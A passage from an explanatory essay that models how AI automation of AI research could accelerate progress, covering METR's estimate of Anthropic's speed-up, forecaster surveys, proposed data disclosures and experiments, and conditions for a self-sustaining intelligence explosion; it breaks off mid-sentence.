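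The last row matters most for the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. In Tadepalli's model, the company adds compute because AI has made its researchers more productive, so AI causes the entire gain, although labour's direct share is only 55%. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right if METR counted the benefits of compute that Anthropic added in response to AI.

The first row is the relevant one for estimating the effect of limiting experiment compute and for judging whether AI labour could keep speeding up progress without more chips. In this example, a government that held compute at its old level would cut the pace from 5.8 to 3.5.

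The choice of comparison also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic must also be able to plausibly attribute this to AI doing research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Whether the company has crossed this threshold could therefore depend on whether compute added because of AI counts as an effect of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

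### What forecasters expected

Few people predicted an acceleration this large so soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

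In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) how likely a threefold acceleration was in the growth of effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better methods. To count, effective compute had to grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

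Both groups thought that faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements made after initial training were the most likely to speed up. On the assumption that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. These medians are only a rough guide because there were so few participants, and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

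The measured speed-up is still some way short of the forecasters' threshold. METR measured a doubling at one company over one year, while the survey asked about a tripling over two years. The two also use different measures, and points on a capability index needn't correspond to a fixed factor of effective compute. Their baselines differ too, but nostalgebraist's comparison suggests this may not matter much. Anthropic's pace before late 2025 was only slightly faster than OpenAI's before OpenAI accelerated in 2024, so Anthropic's new pace is probably a little over twice OpenAI's older one.

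If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 counts as two years' worth at the 2018–2024 pace, the company would need another four years' worth by October 2027 to meet the forecasters' definition. A later two-year period could still qualify if it ended before 2029. Because the doubling happened with more than two years left, the 8% and probably the 20% now look too low. They look much less so if the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models.

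## What data and experiments would settle the numbers?

Anthropic's records already contain many of the figures that would narrow the dispute over its acceleration, including some that METR saw and Anthropic redacted. Forecasters have wanted such figures for a long time. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations*, an early list of fairly cheap studies that could improve AI forecasts, includes the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers and the size of the AI field adjusted for quality. AI Impacts thought someone could estimate the latter by looking closely at a few random samples and perhaps asking experts. Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, asked how to count labour in a way that reflects seniority and talent, how much innovation comes from a few authors, and how much large compute budgets matter for finding new methods. Epoch AI has since collected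 rough ratios of compute to staff spending for four companies, but there are still only guesses about the skill of their researchers.

### What would identify each parameter

Data identify a parameter when they are consistent with only one value of it. Public data on AI rarely do this, because staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency have all grown together.

The weight γ is the easiest to identify. If a company chooses its inputs well, γ equals the share of experiment compute in its spending on experiments and research labour, and its finance department has both figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. It describes compute's share of research spending as easy to report, since companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But to calculate γ, a company has to separate the compute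 it uses for experiments from the compute that runs AI researchers, which the formula counts as labour even though the accounts treat the chips as capital. If a company spends $50 million on experiments, $30 million on staff and $20 million on running AI researchers, its compute share is 70%, but its γ is 50%.

To identify σ, the ratio of compute to labour has to vary a lot, for reasons unrelated to how useful either input is. Company records show how many people and chips each team has, and the ratio probably differs more between teams than between companies. But managers give more chips to the teams that can make the best use of them, so even someone with full access to the records would need something that moved chips between teams by chance.

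Tracking the efficiency of a group that keeps the same people and chips for a long time can identify φ. Under the basic law, regardless of λ, each doubling of efficiency takes such a group 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before (1.4 times if φ is 0.5, twice if φ is 0). Comparing groups of different sizes can identify λ, because a group with ten times the effort reaches its first doubling 10^λ times as fast, whatever φ is. Outsiders can't make these comparisons because the effort at AI companies keeps growing and new frontier models appear only every few months, usually without a figure for training compute. A company could measure its efficiency every month by training small models with its current methods.

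Estimating the quality of researchers, q, requires observing different people working with the same amount of compute. Companies have the relevant data in their project histories, performance reviews and pay records. Chan and colleagues suggest using salaries or compute budgets as proxies for performance, but both are poor measures here. Pay can exaggerate differences in skill, and a company that measures skill by compute budget can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of compute.

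The same records could show where skill belongs in the formula. If skill is part of labour, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.5, doubling skill raises the pace by 16% on a team with a tenth of the usual compute and by 65% on one with ten times as much as usual. If skill instead multiplies all of F, as research taste might, doubling it raises the pace by the same percentage on every team.

### What companies could publish

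Cunningham and colleagues have a wish list of figures that AI companies could measure and realistically share. One of the most important is the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies. Outside estimates depend on guesses about training compute, because many developers stopped disclosing it in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. A company could publish an index of efficiency that starts at 100, which wouldn't reveal the size of any training run. Cunningham and colleagues would also like estimates for training runs of several sizes, to separate methods that help at every size from those that help mainly in large runs.

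Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and inference. They want staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, which would give at least a rough idea of q, and spending on experiments by research area over time. Nothing is public about spending on inference for research, and hardly anything about what companies pay for data, though figures from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI might allow partial estimates.

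They would also like companies to publish total research spending and an index of input prices, since chips get cheaper while wages don't. Suppose a company's research spending triples in a year while chip prices fall by 30% and wages rise by 10%. If two thirds of the money goes to compute, input prices fall by about 19% on average, so research effort grows 3.7-fold. If efficiency triples each year and growth is steady, the returns to research, r, are 0.84, whereas using spending alone would give 1.

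Another measure is AI's own contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. This share could mislead because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI could do most research tasks while progress was still held up by one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also want data on how AI systems perform alone on real training problems, and a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output. For now they rely on a 2023 study of how far inference compute can replace training compute. Its estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth the same as having 16 to 35% more copies of the model. This is a weak estimate of q for AI researchers because it combines results from different tasks and generations of models.

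Chan and colleagues propose several more detailed measures. Companies could count researchers by team, excluding staff who build products or run the business, and use software to record how researchers spend their time. They could report compute separately for each stage of training and for evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. They could also compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks.

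According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in November 2026, AI agents write code and run experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Tracking automated research by measuring only code would therefore miss any shift in who makes those judgements. Chan and colleagues suggest a survey that could detect such a shift by asking how much AI influenced major decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. For everyday work, companies could report in the same categories by using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which rates each task from 0 to 5 for automation. The ratings are so far Epoch AI's own judgements.

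Some companies already publish parts of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. Google has said that AI generates half of its new code, OpenAI has reported how fast its use of compute for internal coding grew, and MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed their spending on research compute and staff. Two people who helped write the wish list said in a note for METR that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. Outsiders can fill some gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute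 that five leading developers use, including rented chips.

A snapshot of compute allocation helps to estimate γ at one date, but estimating σ, λ and φ requires figures for many dates or teams. Companies are reluctant to reveal how they use compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that they report this information to governments confidentially, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. An industry total would improve estimates of r, since it would cover ideas that companies take from one another, but it would be nearly useless for estimating σ because it hides differences between companies and teams.

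Records of individual computing jobs would be much more useful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, purpose, user and model for every job. Dean and Larsen want to use the log to verify an agreed slowdown in AI research, but it would also show how much compute each team used for experiments. They think extra auditing could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

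Deciding which jobs count as research may be harder than logging them. Westover and Sheffield (2026, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*) think the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy for perfect classification, so they would rather count too much than too little. That is sensible for a regulator, but estimating the function from the resulting figures would overstate K, and therefore γ.

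### What experiments would add

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute for an experiment, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answer for both gives λ, and the other two answers show which input is scarcer. Multiplying those two answers together gives a test of σ. Under Cobb-Douglas the product equals the gain from doubling both. It is smaller if labour and compute are complements and larger if they are substitutes. With equal weights and λ = 1, the products are:

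| Substitution between labour and compute | Gain from 2× labour, times gain from 2× compute | Gain from 10× labour, times gain from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 2.12 | 18.8 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| σ = 0.83 | 1.95 | 7.7 |
| σ = 0.67 | 1.88 | 5.3 |
| Gain from raising both together | 2 | 10 |

No manager can tell a gain of 1.88 from one of 2, so asking about a doubling would reveal almost nothing about σ. Asking about a tenfold increase would clearly distinguish between values of σ, but few managers have experienced one.

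Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Suppose a company randomly picks 25 of its 50 teams to get twice their usual chips, gives the other 25 half their usual chips, and repeats the draw each quarter for a year. If a team's quarterly progress typically varies by a factor of two for other reasons, the company could estimate the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, λγ, with a standard error of about 0.07. That would be much better than current estimates, though a fourfold difference in chips is too small to show much about σ.

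Several things could spoil the result. Teams talk to each other, so one team's extra experiments help the others. A quarter may be too short for teams to develop methods that suit their budgets, which would make labour and compute look less substitutable than they are. Progress is also hard to score, because researchers may seem unproductive for months before a breakthrough. The company would also have to deprive some of its best teams of chips, which is probably the main reason nobody has published such an experiment.

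Ho and Whitfill also want scaling studies, which train the same innovations at several sizes to see how well small tests predict large runs. These would help show whether raw compute or the number of near-frontier experiments belongs in the function. But a study limited to successful methods would be biased, since researchers drop ideas that fail in small tests. A company could pick 50 rejected ideas at random and test each at 1% of full scale, together using half the compute of one full run. If all of them failed again, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its rejected ideas would work at that scale. Some might still work only in the largest runs, which few organisations can spare for such a test.

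Researchers could isolate the role of data by training models with every combination of old and new methods and old and new data. Suppose new methods alone make training 1.5 times as efficient, new data alone make it 4 times as efficient, and both together make it 8 times as efficient. Most of the gain comes from data, and a further factor of 1.3 comes from combining the two. In that case, the function should include spending on data as a separate input. Data written by a larger model would distort this comparison, because part of the apparent saving is compute used to train and run the larger model.

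Running Trammell's test with ever larger groups of AI agents would identify λ, provided every group gets the same amount of time. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit on the number of useful agents rises. Trammell suggests making a small language model cheaper to train as the agents' task, and warns that the design has to separate the parallelization penalty from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose λ is 0.7, φ is 0 and one agent raises efficiency by 5% in the time allowed. A hundred agents would then raise it to 2.3 times its starting level. But they would have used up more of the easy ideas, so comparing the growth rates of efficiency would give a λ of only 0.61. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same small improvement instead avoids this error.

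### A design with AI agents

Cunningham and colleagues note that using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper to vary labour and compute separately. A possible experiment would give five groups different numbers of agents and chips, and ask them to cut the compute needed to train a small model to a given performance by 10%. With equal weights and λ = 0.5, the function predicts these speeds relative to the group with 10 agents and 10 chips:

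| Agents | Chips | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

We can estimate λ from the groups with equal numbers of agents and chips, since their speeds don't depend on σ. We can estimate σ from the average speed of the two lopsided groups, and γ from the difference between their speeds, since one will be faster than the other if γ isn't 0.5.

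Half of the runs would start from a basic training program and half from a version that people had already made four times as efficient. If φ is 0, the runs starting from the improved version should take four times as long as the others to raise efficiency by another 10%, and if φ is 0.5, twice as long.

The outcome is T, the number of hours until a group reaches the target and new training runs, ten times as large, confirm the saving. The regression is

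ln(1/T) = a + (λ/ρ) · ln[γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ] − (1−φ) · ln A₀ + e

where L and K are the numbers of agents and chips divided by 10, A₀ is the efficiency of the starting program, a is a separate constant for each research problem, and e is random variation. Nonlinear least squares can estimate all four parameters at once. Runs that haven't succeeded after 48 hours would enter as "longer than 48 hours", which requires a standard extension of the method.

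Five research problems, five groups, two starting points and five repetitions make 250 runs. If the times within a group typically differ by a factor of two, 250 runs would give about an 80% chance of distinguishing a ρ of −0.2 from Cobb-Douglas. Detecting a ρ of −0.5 would take only about 55 runs. The full experiment would use at most about 510,000 chip-hours, or $1 million at $2 an hour, plus the cost of running the agents.

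The training programs should not be public, because the agents might remember improvements they had read about. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided this problem by asking models to discover a technique at least as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. That task tests original research better than a 10% saving does, but such low scores would make it hard to compare groups. The 10% target is easier, but agents may reach it by adjusting settings, without the kind of idea that matters most at the frontier.

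Even a clean result would describe only AI agents working on small models. If σ differs a lot between the five problems, the 250 runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show how much q matters for AI researchers. If the stronger model's advantage grew with the number of chips, this would suggest that its skill mainly acts as extra labour, and that labour and compute are complements.

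### Natural experiments

Events outside a company's control can sometimes replace random assignment. American export controls on AI chips, for example, limit the compute that Chinese developers can buy without directly changing their staff. If λγ is 0.4, cutting a developer's experiment compute to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been should slow its progress to 57% of the pace. Comparing developers inside and outside China before and after the controls could reveal such a slowdown.

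The comparison would be hard to interpret. A developer that had stockpiled chips or rented them abroad would lose less compute than the rules imply. Chinese developers can also adopt published ideas and train on the outputs of foreign models, so their progress depends partly on other companies' experiments. The controls also affect training compute, so weaker models don't necessarily mean slower research.

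A record of how much compute each innovation took to develop would help. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in initial training used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute that went into developing each. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which is much slower than the growth in training compute for the largest models. This is some evidence against the strict near-frontier version of the function. However, the catalogue covers only ideas that succeeded, and companies also use compute on experiments that fail.

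Sudden increases in compute may be more informative. When a new data centre opens, a company's compute can jump within weeks while its staff stays the same. If research goes 20% faster after experiment compute doubles, λγ is 0.26. Companies plan for new chips, so the best cases are those where a delayed grid connection or late delivery moved the date unexpectedly. Outsiders can sometimes see when a data centre opens, but only the company knows how many chips went to experiments and what its researchers achieved in the following months.

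Unexpected departures could similarly help identify q, if a team keeps its chips after losing a leading researcher. But people may leave because a project is going badly, which would make them look more important than they were.

An agreed slowdown would create another natural experiment. In an example by Dean and Larsen, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If experiment compute fell by the same proportion and staff stayed the same, then with equal weights and λ = 1 the pace would drop to 55% of its old level under Cobb-Douglas and to 50% if ρ is −0.5. These results are too close for the drop to reveal much about σ. The drop would be a good measure of γ, but only if the researchers stayed on the same work, and a company trying to slow down would probably move some of them to safety research or products.

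## Would these bottlenecks stop AI from improving itself?

If AI systems took over all the research at an AI company tomorrow, its progress might become several times as fast. That alone would be a one-time speed-up. The company would soon use up the easier improvements, and with the same chips its progress could slow towards the old pace. For progress to keep getting faster, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

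Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration when the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency rises, even though human labour and computing power stay fixed. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because a fully automated company would still slow down if new ideas became harder to find at a fast enough rate. The mathematician I. J. Good had claimed otherwise in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. An acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the work.

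### When better algorithms supply more researchers

Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can replace a human researcher completely. A company's effective labour is then

L = H + A · K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers. If efficiency, A, rises tenfold, the same chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and total labour grows from 2,000 to 11,000. Humans are then a small share of the total, so further increases in A raise labour almost proportionally.

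With this labour in the research function, the growth rate of efficiency is

(dA/dt)/A = θ · F(K, L)^λ / A^(1−φ)

As A rises, the denominator grows because ideas get harder to find, if φ is below 1. The numerator grows because the company has more AI researchers. Growth speeds up only if the numerator grows faster, and that depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute:

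| Substitution | Research effort F as A keeps rising | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | grows like A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | grows like A | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps F, so extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. Growth can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. That is implausible, because people would already be making ever faster progress without AI. If σ is 1, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Since K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, F^λ grows in proportion to A^((1−γ)λ). If σ is above 1, labour can fully make up for missing compute, so labour's weight no longer matters in the long run.

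When φ is below 1, the condition for accelerating progress can be written more simply using r, the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r > 1 when σ is above 1, and if (1−γ) · r > 1 when σ is 1. With Greenblatt's labour share (1−γ) of 0.55, the second condition requires an r above about 1.8. If r is 1.5, the product is 0.83 and progress slows down. If r is 2, the product is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

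Being just above or below that line makes little difference at first. With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 8% longer than the last if r is 1.5, and 3% less time if r is 2. After ten doublings, growth has fallen to 44% of its initial rate if r is 1.5, and risen to 141% if r is 2.

The strict condition for σ below 1 also assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments, as Forethought has argued, labour and experiments grow at the same rate and neither limits the other. The condition is then φ + λ > 1 for any value of σ. If each doubling allows more experiments but fewer than twice as many, experiments grow more slowly than labour and set the pace. For example, if λ is 1 and each doubling allows only 1.4 times as many experiments, φ has to be above 0.5.

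If useful experiments must match the scale of the largest models, and those models keep getting more capable, the saving disappears and the condition is again φ > 1. A company could avoid this for a while by training models of the same capability with less and less compute, and using the compute it saves for experiments. Whether experiments come to need less compute therefore matters as much as whether labour can replace them.

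### An acceleration that must end can still last

The three conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit, so they don't determine what happens over the next hundredfold or thousandfold improvement, which is what most people want to know.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, λ is 1, r is 3, and AI researchers already do nearly all the work. If σ is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), growth can't accelerate indefinitely, but it speeds up until efficiency is 32 times its starting level, when growth is a third faster than at the start. It then slows, but stays above its initial rate until efficiency is about 1,350 times its starting level. If σ is 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), growth speeds up only until efficiency is 4 times its starting level, and falls below its initial rate once efficiency passes 18 times that level. If r were 2 or less, growth wouldn't speed up at all in either case.

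A large one-time speed-up can also produce a lot of progress even if each later doubling takes longer. Forethought assumes that AI software has recently been doubling every three months, so ten doublings would take two and a half years. If full automation made progress 8 times as fast, the next doubling would take 11 days. In the example with r = 1.5, where each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, the company would still get through ten doublings in five and a half months. With r = 2, it would take a little over three months. For forecasting the first year, the size of the initial speed-up may therefore matter more than whether r is high enough for doublings to keep getting faster.

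When the condition for acceleration holds, the formula gives an infinite A at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the generation time, the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop, to shrink towards zero. Suppose building a successor takes 12 months, and each successor is twice as capable and takes half as long to build the next. The generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, capability doubles every month from the fifth generation on, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth. Training runs and tests have steps that must happen in order, so some minimum seems certain, though nobody knows how short it is.

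The same delay limits how quickly an advantage can build up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much a small improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next step. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, no matter how much compute or how many researchers the company adds. The ratio falls as the remaining improvements get harder, so even strong compounding can be temporary.

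In Burtsev's basic model, more chips and people speed up progress without changing the ratio. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a weak feedback loop, or have a loop strong enough to compound before anyone notices progress accelerating. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is consistent with either a weak loop or one strong enough to compound.

### How strong is the loop now?

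Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop without first estimating σ. A better algorithm makes models more capable, a more capable model does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a weak link weakens the whole. In their calibration, progress accelerates by itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

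They put the returns to research at 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in training compute. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

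To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers in an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold speed-up. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop would then be 0.56, a little over half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

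Later reports of larger speed-ups would raise the 9%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers 10 to 12 times as productive by October 2026, as Cotra's estimate and the staff polls suggest, the same calculation gives 14 to 16% per point, which is close to the threshold. But two corrections would lower these figures. First, newer models score higher than Opus 4.8, and if the gain came over 25 points instead of 16, a tenfold speed-up would give only 9% per point. Second, these are gains in labour, while the threshold refers to total research effort, including experiment compute. With equal Cobb-Douglas weights, a tenfold rise in labour is a 3.2-fold rise in effort, or 7% per point over 16 points. The same adjustment would reduce the figure for the original fourfold speed-up from 9% to 4%.

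An average over nearly two years can also hide a recent change. If research effort doubled over the last five points alone, each point added 14%. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It rests on the assumption that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but a better measurement of how fast efficiency grows could reverse that conclusion.

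AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose half the cost of training comes from something AI can improve, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips, and half from something it can't. Making the first half ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even unlimited improvement to that half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve at an accelerating rate on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, while improving more slowly at other work.

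### More researchers and more kinds of work

All of these conditions assume that a growing number of AI researchers can work at the same time. Trammell argues that this depends on parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research and putting the results together. There are three possibilities once AI does the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual conditions apply.
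- If it improves more slowly than that, but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

For example, suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 1, experiments are not a bottleneck, and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency does. If the company can use all of them, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If it can use only 1.68 times as many researchers after each doubling, the next takes 0.84 times as long. At 1.41 times as many, every doubling takes equally long, and below that, each takes longer than the one before.

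So in Trammell's model, automation with fixed inputs won't lead to an explosion if efficiency has historically grown more slowly than research inputs. If efficiency has grown faster, an explosion is possible but not guaranteed, because it also depends on how quickly the limit on parallel work rises.

Like the apple-picking model, Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute does on those tasks.

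Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At that value, if people had to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could produce alone. If people had to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit would be 366 times. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, chips that can do the work of 1,000 researchers still do only that much work, and the company has to spread it over more tasks.

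Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and both have to be above 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In logarithms, that is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with about 46% of the growth due to better software. On METR's tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability a return of 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

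The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for all of them 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

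The four estimates of that rate that Tadepalli combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put the return on efficiency anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4. The return on capability is also less certain than it looks, because METR didn't choose its 96 tasks as a representative sample of AI research, and work with no clear measure of success may be harder to automate than other work of the same length. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so there could still be a shortage of chips for experiments even if both returns were well above 1.

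### Why forecasters disagree

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think a software-driven explosion is plausible because the returns to software research have been high. In Forethought's later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden start with the estimate of r for computer vision, about 1.4, and raise it to 4 with adjustments much like Eth and Davidson's. They then lower it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, because the number of chips for experiments stops growing, researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and returns should worsen over time. Their r already includes labour's exponent of 0.5, so it should be compared directly with 1. Their estimate of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 2.4 in the notation used above.

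Davidson and Houlden also guess that AI software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Training a system able to automate AI research might take 10^28 operations, while they estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Much of what people learn has nothing to do with AI research, so an ideal learner might need far fewer. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude, and progress then begins to slow.

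They estimate a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year with no additional chips, and a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress. Here, a year of progress means the recent yearly progress from software and chips combined. The forecast depends heavily on the adjustments to r, particularly the ones that almost triple it, for which they have little direct evidence. But because they expect an initial speed-up of about eightfold, progress could still be very fast that year even if r were somewhat lower.

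The AI Futures Project expected faster progress in *AI 2027*. Its median forecast was eight months from an AI system that codes better than any human to one that far surpasses the best human researchers. Forethought estimates that this advance would take about six years at recent rates, and gives a 20% chance to even faster progress. The AI Futures Project based its forecast less on estimates of r than on how long people would take to build such a system without AI's help and how much AI would shorten that time.

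Research taste explains much of this optimism, because better taste could keep raising the limit on progress even if labour and experiments are complements. If taste multiplies the whole of F and grows like A^t, the condition when σ is below 1 changes from φ > 1 to φ + λt > 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, taste would have to improve by more than 41% each time efficiency doubled to meet this condition. Nobody has measured whether it does, and taste can't improve forever if there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from an experiment.

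Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more sceptical. The estimates of r they made with Anson Ho leave an explosion possible, but the evidence is mixed, and correcting for fixed experiment compute brings most of the estimates below 1. They also seem to expect better algorithms to add less to AI research labour than the AI Futures Project does, which could decide whether the product of r and the labour share exceeds 1. In the example with r = 2 and a labour share of 0.55, the product is 1.1 if labour doubles whenever efficiency does, but only 0.55 if labour rises by 41%. According to Forethought, Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubt that an acceleration from software alone would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, as the comparison with manufacturing suggested.

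In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the loop. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He gives several reasons, including that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive figures for AI's contribution translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may be needed to prevent a slowdown.

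Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that the loop would have to be only 1.8 times as strong. Most of the gap could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps. With the other values unchanged, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that AI raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, instead of 4. Greenblatt's estimate that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast would fit this, but Anthropic's later estimates would not. Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment a month later weakens that argument, though a doubling at one company doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

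### Does compute have to stay fixed?

Forecasters hold compute fixed to find out whether better software alone would be enough. This simplification is reasonable for an acceleration that lasts a few months, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. It is unrealistic over longer periods, because more capable AI brings in more money, which companies spend on chips.

Growing compute matters even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose σ is 1, AI does nearly all the research, and the compute for experiments and for AI researchers grows at the same rate g. In the long run, efficiency grows at the rate

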